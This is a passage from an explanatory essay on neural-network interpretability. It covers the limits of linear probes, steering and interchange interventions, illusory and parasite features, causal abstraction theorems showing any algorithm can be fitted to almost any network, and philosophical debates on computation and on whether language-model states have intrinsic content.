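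They deleted these directions from BERT's final activations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The words were visible in the input, so BERT got 94% of them right before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed (of 768) | Words right after removal | After random removal |
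|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about parts of speech did much more damage than removing random directions. Removing information about phrase boundaries did no damage, although a probe could decode them well. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removing them, though six is a small sample.

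The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the final layer, where all that remains is to choose a word. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries earlier. The result also depends on the task. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, BERT got 57.7% of them right. Removing phrase boundaries lowered this to between 56% and 57%, a slightly larger drop than random removal caused.

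The figures for grammatical relations show that the method can remove too much. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves so little information that even removing random directions was disastrous. To check whether removal had destroyed other information, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. Performance recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal must have destroyed other information too. The method can also remove too little. Linear probes cannot detect the exclusive-or of two numbers, so the procedure would stop before deleting it, and a later nonlinear layer could still use it.

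Another way to test use is to remove individual units, as Hayne and colleagues (2022) did in *Much Easier Said Than Done* with four image networks (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). Linear probes give the most weight to units that respond selectively to one category, but removing those units reduced performance only slightly, and sometimes not at all. A unit's selectivity and average activity together predicted the damage better. Hayne and colleagues think we can learn something about how a network works from probes, because the units that probes pick out partly overlap with those that matter for performance.

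### Directions for reading and directions for changing

Sometimes the direction a probe finds does control the network's output. Nanda and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's moves by adding the directions for "mine" and "yours", and Hao and Linzen found that altering a linear encoding of subject number in BERT predictably affected its verbs. But even when the network uses a property, the direction that best decodes the property may be the wrong one to use for changing it.

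Suppose that an activation combines the strength of the plural with that of an unrelated feature, such as formality:

h = (plural + formality, formality)

A probe has to subtract the second number from the first to read the plural, so its direction is (1, −1). An experimenter would have to add (1, 0) to increase the plural by 1 without affecting formality. If she adds the probe's direction instead, the plural increases by 2 and formality drops by 1. The second number carries no information about the plural, but subtracting it cancels out formality. Emneby and colleagues credit Haufe and colleagues with showing in 2014 that decoders of brain activity can rely heavily on measurements that contain no signal.

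Emneby and colleagues found a more extreme form of the problem in probes for numerical properties. If we describe the activations by directions along which they vary independently, linear regression gives each direction the weight

weight = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression has no penalty, so λ is zero. Imagine that the network relies on a direction with a variance of 100 and a covariance of 8 with the property. It ignores another direction, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. The ordinary probe gives the useful direction a weight of 0.08 and the useless one a weight of 10, because it divides by such a small number. With λ/n = 1, the weights are about 0.08 and 0.001.

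They tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". The next digit the model predicts gives the decade. They then swapped one direction between two people and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the second person's. They compared this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the direction that makes these swaps work best and does not try to decode anything.

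| Method | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after interchange |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with the best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Guessing the average birth year would give an error of 1 in the first column, and leaving the activations alone would give 13.7 in the second. The probe that read the birth year best therefore had no useful effect on the model's answer. Some of its accuracy probably came from overfitting, since Emneby and colleagues trained and tested it on the same prompts. But they found the same pattern in a small transformer where they could use every possible input of up to eight symbols. In that transformer, the ordinary probe's directions were almost perpendicular to those that DAS found, at 89.8 degrees, while the best penalised probe's were 28.9 degrees away. A penalty is only a partial remedy,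 because making it too strong worsened the interventions again, and the researchers had to run interventions to find the right strength.

### Curved paths

Pushing activations in a straight line can also fail because they lie along a curve. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave the language model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. In this limited sense, the model has a belief about the mean and the spread, and researchers can check both in its output.

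Researchers probed a model's activations for nine means, from 300 to 700, with the same spread. Accuracy rose from 87% in the earliest layer to 99% in the last. They then tried to shift activations for a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by moving them halfway along the straight line to the average activation for 700. The mean of the model's predictions moved to 500, but their spread became much too large. Moving the activations along the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 also distorted the spread. When the researchers followed the curve through the average activations for the means in between, the spread stayed close to 100.

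For example, suppose the activations for means of 300, 500 and 700 lie on a half-circle, at (−10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 0). A probe can separate 300 from 700 perfectly using only the first number. But moving the activation for 300 halfway towards the one for 700 puts it at (0, 0), which is 10 units away from the activation for 500 and unlike anything the model normally computes. If later layers treat distance from the centre as confidence, they will produce a very uncertain prediction.

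Sarfati and colleagues describe this as a difference between how the model encodes the mean and how a probe can read it. They stayed closer to the intended distributions by combining a series of probes, one for each mean, but only over part of the range, roughly 300 to 500.

An independent reproduction confirmed the main steering results but, even with the original code, did not match all of the published figures on the probes' geometry. Sarfati and colleagues had estimated how well a probe for an intermediate mean could be predicted from its neighbours, and the reproduction found much lower similarity. They had also reported an unusual change in the probes' geometry at the last layer, which disappeared when the probes were trained with a different algorithm. These discrepancies concern the probes, whose directions depend partly on how they are trained, and don't affect the comparison between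 straight and curved paths. The experiments cover only numerical beliefs, and nobody yet knows how common such curves are for properties like truth.

### Which parts of a probe matter

The largest components of a probe's direction may not explain why it affects the network. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, started from a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B whose direction was already known to influence the model's answers. They decomposed this direction with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features, where chance would give two or three.

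The researchers told the model to answer incorrectly and removed different groups of features:

- Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers with 16 features, and 27% with 54.
- Removing equally many features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%.
- Removing random features changed 1%.

The model still answered "True" or "False" in every test, so the changes weren't a sign of general breakdown. The shared features predictably had more effect, because the researchers had chosen them partly for their influence on the output. The more informative result is that the other features had little effect even though they contributed strongly to the probe's direction. The contrast was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other.

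Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The model was no more accurate than before. Removing the features therefore made the model answer "False" more often, but this doesn't show that the model uses them to distinguish true statements from false ones.

A probe can be equally accurate on two networks that respond differently to an intervention. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both text and images, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, and reports probe accuracies of at least 99.9% at every layer of both. Changing a single direction in Chameleon-7B had the intended effect. In the part of BAGEL that interprets inputs, changing either one direction or a set of 16 had no effect specific to the spatial information under study. Chameleon-7B's layers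 also differed in how much they influenced the result, though the probe did equally well on all of them.

Activations can also affect a network's answer even when probes decode little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image didn't change the answer, probably because no later layer remained to pass the information on. In the middle layers, replacing the activations changed the answer, although probes could decode little about the count there. The intervention doesn't show whether those middle-layer activations carry the count in a form the probes couldn't decode or carry something else the network needs in order to count, such as where the objects are.

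### How interventions can mislead

Both steering and interchange can create activations that no input would produce. Sarfati and colleagues point out that small pushes may have almost no effect, while large ones can make the output degenerate. An experimenter who adjusts the size of the push may therefore find one that works only because it takes the network outside its normal range.

Interchange seems safer because its values come from real inputs, but each value comes from one direction only, and the combined activation may still be unnatural. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an interchange can have exactly the intended effect through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. An activation of three numbers is enough to illustrate this:

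- The first number is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but the next layer ignores it.
- The second number is 0 for every input, though the next layer would respond to it if it changed.
- The third number is also 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the network relies on it.

The next layer computes the third number plus twice the second. The result is 1 for a plural subject, (1, 0, 1), and −1 for a singular one, (−1, 0, −1). Suppose an experimenter interchanges the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, with the plural as base and the singular as source. The formula subtracts 1 from each of the first two numbers, which gives (0, −1, 1). The next layer then computes 1 − 2 = −1, the same result as for a singular subject.

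The experimenter seems to have found where the network stores whether the subject is singular or plural, but the third number hasn't changed. She has used a number that the network ignores to disturb another that normally never varies. She could detect the illusion by interchanging each of those two numbers separately, which would have no effect. DAS could also settle on such a direction, since it searches for whatever makes interchanges work. If the alignment map can use functions of any complexity, the search has even more freedom to produce misleading matches.

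A network may use a property even if an experimenter's attempt to remove it leaves the output unchanged, because the network may contain a second copy that it can use instead. To conclude that the network doesn't use the property, researchers would have to find and remove every copy without damaging anything else, which is difficult because of the problems Elazar and colleagues encountered.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

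Interventions test a direction that a researcher has already found. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Bushnaq and Chughtai argue that methods that look at one layer's activations in isolation tend to find the wrong directions. They distinguish features of the activations, which help describe the statistical patterns at a layer, from features of the model, which the model uses in its own computations. They mainly criticize methods such as sparse autoencoders that divide activations into features without using labels. But much of the argument also applies to probes, because they have no access to what later layers do either.

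Structure in the data can produce features that the network doesn't use. Bushnaq and Chughtai imagine a model that receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated. If every input happens to lie on a complicated curve, the activations will follow a curve too, and a researcher may think it important even though the model never uses it.

The computation itself can also leave information in the activation that the network never uses. A network can compute the absolute value of x with two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). For x = 3 the units give (3, 0), and for x = −3 they give (0, 3). The next layer adds them and gets 3 both times. A linear probe can subtract them instead and recover x, including its sign. The sign is in the activation because the network uses two units to compute the absolute value, and nothing later depends on it. Bushnaq and Chughtai give a larger example in which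 ten units approximate x². The next layer uses only one weighted sum of them, and a researcher looking at the ten units alone has no reason to prefer that sum to any other.

In a third example, a model processes images of red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Later layers might read colour and shape separately, or treat each of the four combinations as a unit. Linear probes could succeed for both "red" and "red square" in the same activations. A sparse autoencoder with four features would probably learn one for each combination, because then only one feature is active per image instead of two. That result comes from the method and isn't evidence of which division the model uses.

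Bushnaq and Chughtai recommend using information from several layers, from gradients (which measure how sensitive the output is to each activation) or from the weights. They doubt that any public method yet handles all their examples. Several readers commented on their post that one could find features first and then use interventions to discard those that don't matter. Bushnaq and Chughtai agreed that this gives some evidence, but they thought it left most of the problem unsolved, because a decomposition is supposed to work out the model's features from its later computations.

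The choice between describing an activation as "red square" and as "red" plus "square" can matter for predicting what the model will do when someone changes the colour but not the shape, because the two descriptions may give different predictions. Another reader considered the choice unimportant because either description would tell a person what the model had represented. That is reasonable if the goal is a readable summary of the activation.

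## Learned codes that have no external standard

An intervention can show that a network uses some difference in its activations without showing what the difference stands for. Telegraph operators could look up what a signal meant in a code table, and engineers write similar tables for a neural network's inputs and outputs. A language model comes with a list that pairs every token with a number, and an image classifier comes with a list of the categories its outputs stand for. Nobody writes such a table for the hidden layers. The correct answers used in training specify the output but not the hidden activations, so any activations will do if the later layers turn them into the right output.

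### Two networks that behave identically

A small network sorts photographs of cats and dogs. Its linear hidden layer has two units, whose values are (1, 0) for every cat and (0, 1) for every dog. The output weights are (1, −1), so the output score is the first value minus the second, and a positive score means "cat". A researcher trains a linear probe on the hidden layer, and the probe learns the same weights as the output layer. An engineer then copies the network, swaps the two hidden units in the copy, and swaps the output weights to compensate.

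| | Original network | Swapped network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for a cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Activation for a dog | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Output weights | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Output score for a cat and a dog | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Old probe's score for a cat and a dog | 1 and −1 | −1 and 1 (both wrong) |
| Weights of a newly trained probe | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The two networks give the same output for every photograph, but the old probe classifies every cat in the swapped network as a dog. A new probe classifies every photograph correctly because it learns which activations belong to cats from photographs the researcher has labelled. The activation (1, 0) therefore doesn't by itself stand for a cat. If it stands for anything, it does so because of which photographs produce it and what the output layer does with it.

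Electronic circuits illustrate the same point more simply. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes a logic gate that works with two voltages, 0 and +5. If +5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND, so its output is true only when both inputs are. If an observer switches the labels so that 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes OR, with no change to the gate itself. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) replies to such arguments that labels such as "cat" for a hidden activation may depend on an observer, but the system's causal structure does not. In both cat-and-dog networks, one hidden unit responds to cats and raises the score for "cat", although its position differs between the networks.

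### How far the freedom extends

The swap is one of infinitely many changes that would leave the outputs alone. Suppose a linear layer with weights W turns the input x into the activation h, and a second linear layer with weights V turns h into the output y. Let M be any invertible matrix, meaning any linear transformation that another one can undo. An engineer can multiply the first layer's weights by M and cancel the effect in the second:

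h = Wx, y = Vh

h′ = MWx, y = VM⁻¹h′

The output is the same because M⁻¹M has no effect. For example, M might turn each activation (a, b) into (2a + b, a + b). Cats then have the activation (2, 1) and dogs (1, 1), and the output weights become (2, −3). The scores are still 4 − 3 = 1 for a cat and 2 − 3 = −1 for a dog.

The old probe's weights, translated in the same way, also become (2, −3). The average activation for cats minus the average for dogs is now (1, 0), which is 56 degrees from the probe's weights. In the original network, both methods gave (1, −1). The angle between two directions, which researchers often report as a fact about a network, can therefore depend on how the network happens to express its activations. Lee and Kondor's argument about which probes to allow started from this freedom in how activations are expressed.

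Nonlinear units considerably limit how an engineer can change a network's internal code without changing its output. Many networks apply the function max(0, x) to each hidden unit separately, which turns negative values into zero. If two units have the values 3 and −1, adding them first and then applying the function gives 2, but applying the function first and then adding gives 3. An engineer therefore can't generally mix such units before the function and undo the mixing afterward. She can still reorder them, and she can multiply a unit by a positive number if she divides its outgoing weights by the same number. These are the only invertible linear changes that work for all possible values.

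Each of BERT's layers contains 3,072 nonlinear units, which can be reordered in more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ ways without changing the network's behaviour. The 768-number activations that researchers usually probe in BERT can also be rotated, because the layers write to them and read from them through linear maps that can be changed to compensate, apart from a normalisation step that needs a small adjustment. Training may still favour some of these versions of the network over others, but they all behave identically.

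### Layers as sender and receiver

Someone who thinks that codes rest on conventions could say that the two cat-and-dog networks follow different conventions. On this view, the hidden layer in each network is the sender and the output layer is the receiver. Training settles their signals without any agreement, much as reinforcement settled the lantern signals in Skyrms's signalling games.

The comparison fits well in several ways. The swap shows that another code would have worked equally well. Neither layer's part of the code can change alone, because swapping the hidden units without the output weights would make every answer wrong. The interests of sender and receiver can't conflict, since training adjusts both to reduce the same error. Training also coordinates them more directly than the urns did, because each adjustment to the hidden layer depends on the current output weights. If the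 first output weight starts out positive, for example, training raises the first hidden unit's value for cats. The random starting weights therefore influence which code develops, as the first night's luck did for Revere and the sexton.

A later layer determines what the network does with an activation, just as Revere's own reading of the lanterns, not the bystander's, determined his preparations. The old probe fails in the swapped network because it decodes the activations differently from the output layer.

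But Lewis and Skyrms began with a fixed set of messages. Before anyone hung a lantern, the troops could come by land or by sea, and Revere had two preparations to choose from. In a network, the designers fix the inputs and the final outputs, but nobody lists the messages that one hidden layer should send to the next. A hidden layer of an image classifier produces a different activation for almost every photograph. That activation might signal the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the category *cat*. We can't tell which from the receiver's response, because the response is usually another list of numbers, which raises the same difficulty one layer later. The designers' list of categories settles what the numbers mean only at the output. Transformers complicate this further because each layer adds its result to the activation it received, so several later layers can read the same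 activation in different ways.

A network's code can also drift during training. If the hidden activations in the cat-and-dog network slowly rotate and the output weights rotate with them, the network makes no mistakes along the way. But after half a turn, cats have the activation (−1, 0) and dogs (0, −1), so the old probe gets both wrong. Revere and the sexton couldn't move gradually from one code to the other without misunderstanding some signals. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) may have seen a code change in a small network they trained. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they report that interchanges based on a linear map became more accurate early in training and then less accurate, while those based on a nonlinear map continued to work. They hypothesize that the network first encoded the relevant variables in a simple form and later in a more complicated one.

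Drift in a network's code is a smaller problem for a researcher who freezes the network before probing it, because the fixed weights determine how each layer responds. But a probe can go out of date when engineers train the model further. Drift also means that there is no originally agreed code against which to judge the network's current one correct or corrupted.

Finally, training never adjusts the network to suit the probe, so the probe plays no part in setting the encoding convention. A codebreaker plays no part in setting the enemy's convention either, but she can assume that one mapping is correct. The later layers can serve in place of a codebook only if their responses rule out most of the mappings that a researcher might propose.

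### A rock that computes

In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers debating what it takes for a physical object to run a program argued about whether anything rules out such mappings. Shagrir attributes an early version of the problem to Ian Hinckfuss, who pointed out that a bucket of water in the sun could have the functional organisation of a human being if one sorts its states suitably.

Hilary Putnam gave a proof of a similar claim in his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs it step by step. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. For example, an automaton might alternate between two states, A and B. A rock can be matched to this automaton between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and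 gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. If s₁ to s₇ are its states during the seven successive minutes, we can define "a" as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "b" as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input.

Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address first published in 1990, illustrated the claim with the wall behind him. He said it was running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same structure as the program. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably avoid this result, but he considered it a deeper problem that a physical state counts as computational only relative to someone who interprets it that way.

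Chalmers objected that Putnam's mapping describes only what happened to the rock during those seven minutes. A system that runs a program would also have behaved correctly if circumstances had been different. If a gust of wind had disturbed the rock at 12:03, it might not have gone on to a state in the right group. And if the automaton has other states, C and D, that didn't come up, the mapping doesn't cover them.

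But Chalmers also showed that an object needs only a clock and a dial to meet both objections. The clock goes through its states reliably whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the successive clock states stand for A, B, A, B and so on. With the dial at 2, they stand for C, D, C, D. The object then makes the correct transitions from every starting state. Chalmers's solution was to use automata whose states have several components, and to require a separate part of the physical system for each component.

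*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) raises the same problem for neural networks. A researcher who may choose any encoding map can find virtually any system of logic in any network. A natural response is to apply the condition Chalmers set for the rock and accept a mapping only if the network also behaves as the proposed algorithm would when an experimenter changes its internal states. Interchange interventions test this condition, so one might expect them to exclude the bad mappings.

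### Any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that they don't. Their proof concerns causal abstraction, a framework for deciding whether a network implements a given algorithm. An algorithm here is a set of inputs, intermediate variables and an output, with each variable after the inputs computed from earlier ones. A reversible alignment map φ translates the activation at a layer into a list of equally many numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's intermediate variables. To test the map with an interchange, an experimenter replaces the number that stands for one variable in the base with its value from the source, translates the result back into an activation with φ⁻¹, and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's after the same replacement.

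If the outputs match for every pair of inputs and every variable, the network implements the algorithm by this definition. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The theorem holds for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images satisfy this.
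- Different inputs give different activations at every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved something similar for trained language models.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

None of these conditions requires the network to work anything like the algorithm.

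A small case shows how the proof works. A network receives two numbers, each 0 or 1, and reports whether they differ. One proposed algorithm stores the first number and then compares it with the second. A rival algorithm stores whether the numbers differ and then reports what it stored. Because the four inputs produce four different activations, an alignment map can translate them into (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4):

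| Input | Translated activation |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | (2, 2) |
| 1, 0 | (3, 3) |
| 1, 1 | (4, 4) |

Each half of a translated activation now identifies the whole input. Let the first half stand for the stored variable, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. The interchange takes the first half from the source and the second from the base, giving (3, 2). No input produces this combination, so the map can still send it anywhere. Under the first algorithm, the stored number becomes 1, which matches the base's second number, so the output should be "same". The map therefore sends (3, 2) to an unused activation that leads the rest of the network to output "same". Under the rival algorithm, the stored variable still has the value "differ", so a second map sends (3, 2) to an activation that leads to "differ". Both maps pass every test for their respective algorithms if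 the other combinations are assigned in the same way.

The general proof repeats this layer by layer, and there are always enough unused activations to do so, because uncountably many activations lead to each output while inputs and interchanges produce only countably many. The resulting map is in effect a lookup table that runs the algorithm itself and uses the network only to produce the answer.

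The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could find such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. In one task, a small network with three hidden layers received four lists of numbers and had to determine whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. With linear maps, the algorithm that first compares each pair fitted the early layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network made the comparisons. With nonlinear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the comparisons were made. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, where guessing would get about 50%.

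The next experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps fitted this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's last condition. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most powerful map was almost perfect throughout training. The linear map's accuracy followed the model's performance more closely.

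Nobody knew for certain which algorithm the trained networks in those experiments used, so Sutter and colleagues also trained small networks to follow a known one. Each network computed "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is logically equivalent to "Q and (P or R)". They trained one network to compute the intermediate steps of the first formula in its second layer, and another to compute those of the second. Linear maps distinguished the two algorithms, with almost perfect accuracy for the one the network was trained to follow and about 75% or 65% for the other. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms fitted both networks almost perfectly.

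Intervention alone therefore doesn't establish what a code means. It tests the network and a map together, and a powerful enough map can supply whatever the network lacks. Researchers had already raised the same problem about probes when they asked whether a complex probe had found a property or computed it. Linear maps may miss nonlinear codes, but Sutter and colleagues, who call the choice of map a dilemma, know of no principled way to decide how much more complexity to allow.

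### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that restricting the maps to linear ones isn't a safe solution when the evidence for a nonlinear code is weak. They imagine a copy of a language model with one extra unit, which is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. No later layer reads this unit, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. Yet a linear map can make it appear that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

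Suppose an activation consists of this gender unit g and a number n that determines the verb, with −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), since both are singular. The map translates (g, n) into (g, n − g), so "the man" becomes (−1, 0). Replacing the first value with the one from "the woman" gives (1, 0), and translating back gives g = 1 and n = 0 + 1 = 1, which changes the verb from "is" to "are". The map has added the change in gender to n, a connection that doesn't exist in the network.

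The 2026 experiments found such features in real models, using rotations followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, swapping the gender of the subject made plural verbs more likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. They changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81 by replacing this variable with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry. A published benchmark had proposed this variable as a plausible part of how models add. But when the researchers removed both coordinates from the activations, the model's accuracy in addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence against the proposed variable but not proof, because the model may have compensated for the loss.

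Plotting the two coordinates also helped expose the problem. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer. For number agreement, which the model does compute, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In Makelov and colleagues' earlier illusion, the interchange disturbed a direction that normally never varies, but a parasite feature can work through a direction that the model uses all the time, so checking for unnatural activations may not reveal it.

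Rotations alone were less effective at finding these features, though the paper proves that rotations can also produce them under stricter conditions. A successful match is therefore still not trustworthy when the map is limited, although a false match is harder to achieve.

### What an explanation has to predict

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but keep the definition it seems to undermine. They say a network implements an algorithm if its variables can be translated into new ones without losing information, and the new variables can then be grouped into those of the algorithm. If any translation is allowed, almost every network implements every algorithm. They don't find this absurd, because each translation would let an experimenter control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they think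 some true claims of this kind don't explain anything.

One example from Geiger and colleagues is a machine that receives two pairs of objects and reports whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The machine stores whether the first pair matches and the final answer. Together these determine whether the second pair matches, so a translation can describe the machine as storing the result for each pair separately. But to change the result for one pair, an experimenter would have to replace whole functions inside the machine instead of setting a stored value. Many people would feel that the machine doesn't really solve the task by comparing each pair. Geiger and colleagues think this feeling reflects a judgement about what makes a good explanation.

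They point out that researchers almost never want to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Researchers see a small sample of what a system does and want to predict what it will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, provided she can tell the arrows apart. A mapping supports such predictions only if the system applies the same variables to new inputs, which is unlikely if the mapping relies on states that are "sufficiently foreign to the way the system itself works". As evidence that good mappings help, they cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used variables found with linear maps to predict how language models would perform on altered versions of a task.

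Geiger and colleagues understate the problem when they add that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the mappings in the theorem. That is true of only one algorithm, which stores the whole first list in the task with four lists. The map's accuracy for that algorithm stayed near 50%, although a map trained on only 1,000 examples could memorise them. Sutter and colleagues learned such maps for the other algorithms, and those maps worked on unseen test examples.

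A further result from the Pythia experiments supports the reply better. In the main experiment, the training and test sentences differed but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that had not appeared in training, they could no longer fit the algorithm to the untrained model. In the fully trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear one still fairly accurate. The maps for the untrained model had evidently learned something about particular names, whereas the trained model treated new names like old ones. Prediction on new names thus distinguished two models that had looked alike when judged by interchange accuracy on familiar names.

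How well a test on new inputs works depends on which inputs the researcher tries. Unseen sentences with familiar names would not have revealed the problem with the map for the untrained model. The maps for the two logical formulas both worked on unseen examples, so testing on such examples could not identify which algorithm the researchers had built into the network. The supposed link between gender and verbs is easier to rule out, because it predicts that the model will write "the woman are", which it doesn't. The carry variable is harder to rule out, because an algorithm that carries ones predicts the right answer to every sum, as does any other correct method of addition. The evidence against it came from removing the coordinates to test whether the model needed them.

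On this reply, a researcher can test a proposed mapping, and the mapping can fail, even though there is no codebook to check it against. She chooses the test according to what she wants to explain, but her wishes don't affect the result. The test also gives a sensible result for the cat-and-dog networks, because a map adjusted for the swap predicts the second network's behaviour exactly as well as the original map predicted the first's. She therefore has no reason to regard either arrangement as the true code. If two mappings describe different algorithms but predict the same behaviour on every input and after every intervention she can think of, then on this reply she can choose between them only by their simplicity and her own purposes.

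## Content and error without a convention

Researchers can find out what a network does with an activation and still not know whether the activation is wrong. To judge that, they need a standard of correctness, and hidden layers have no code table to provide one. Philosophers had already faced the same problem with brains. Most have looked for the standard in the system's history or in how its other parts use the state.

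### Derived and intrinsic content

The letters "cat" on a sign are about cats only because English speakers use them that way. Content that depends on interpreters or conventions is derived. Intrinsic content belongs to a state whether or not anyone interprets it. Brain states are the usual example, because a monkey can see a snake even though nobody has decided what its neurons mean.

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that some internal states of language models have intrinsic content too. They apply the term broadly, counting ordinary human sentences as intrinsically meaningful. Their example of merely extrinsic meaning is a word that ants happen to trace in the sand. In a later post with the same title, they add that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

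Their argument sets two conditions. First, the state must carry information about something in the world, though the connection may be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it. A language model learns about uranium from text written by people who deal with the world. Second, the state must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information. This condition is harder to meet, because the immediate function of a language model is to predict the next token, and it can succeed or fail at that without any reference to uranium.

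Coelho Mollo and Millière meet the second condition mainly by appealing to the training that comes after text prediction. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Training then makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Internal states that track the relevant facts persist because tracking those facts leads to better answers, so the states acquire the function of tracking them. The states keep this function even though the model may still make mistakes, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping blood.

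They argue more tentatively that text prediction alone can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network that tracks the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences. Othello-GPT is their main example, because states that tracked the board helped it predict legal moves. They expect this mostly in limited domains with clear rules.

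The argument from later training may establish that some states have the function of tracking something outside the text, but not whether they track the truth or the judges' opinion of it. Judges reward what they believe to be true. If they all believe that bats are blind, training will favour a state that tracks their opinions over one that tracks the facts about bats. On most questions the two states would earn the same reward. Truth probes face the same problem, since they rely on annotators' labels.

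Other critics reject the conclusion. According to *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, a speaker's intentions and other attitudes determine which of an expression's possible meanings it has, and language models have no such attitudes. Even if this argument about outputs is sound, a network's internal states could still have content. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of connection to the world matters, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. A reader who commented on the later post pointed out that engineers also tune the controllers in ordinary machines until they work, and asked what makes training different. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a well-tuned controller has very simple content. Otherwise, they need to explain why adjusting millions of weights creates content but adjusting a controller's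 three settings does not.

### A raccoon at the cat flap

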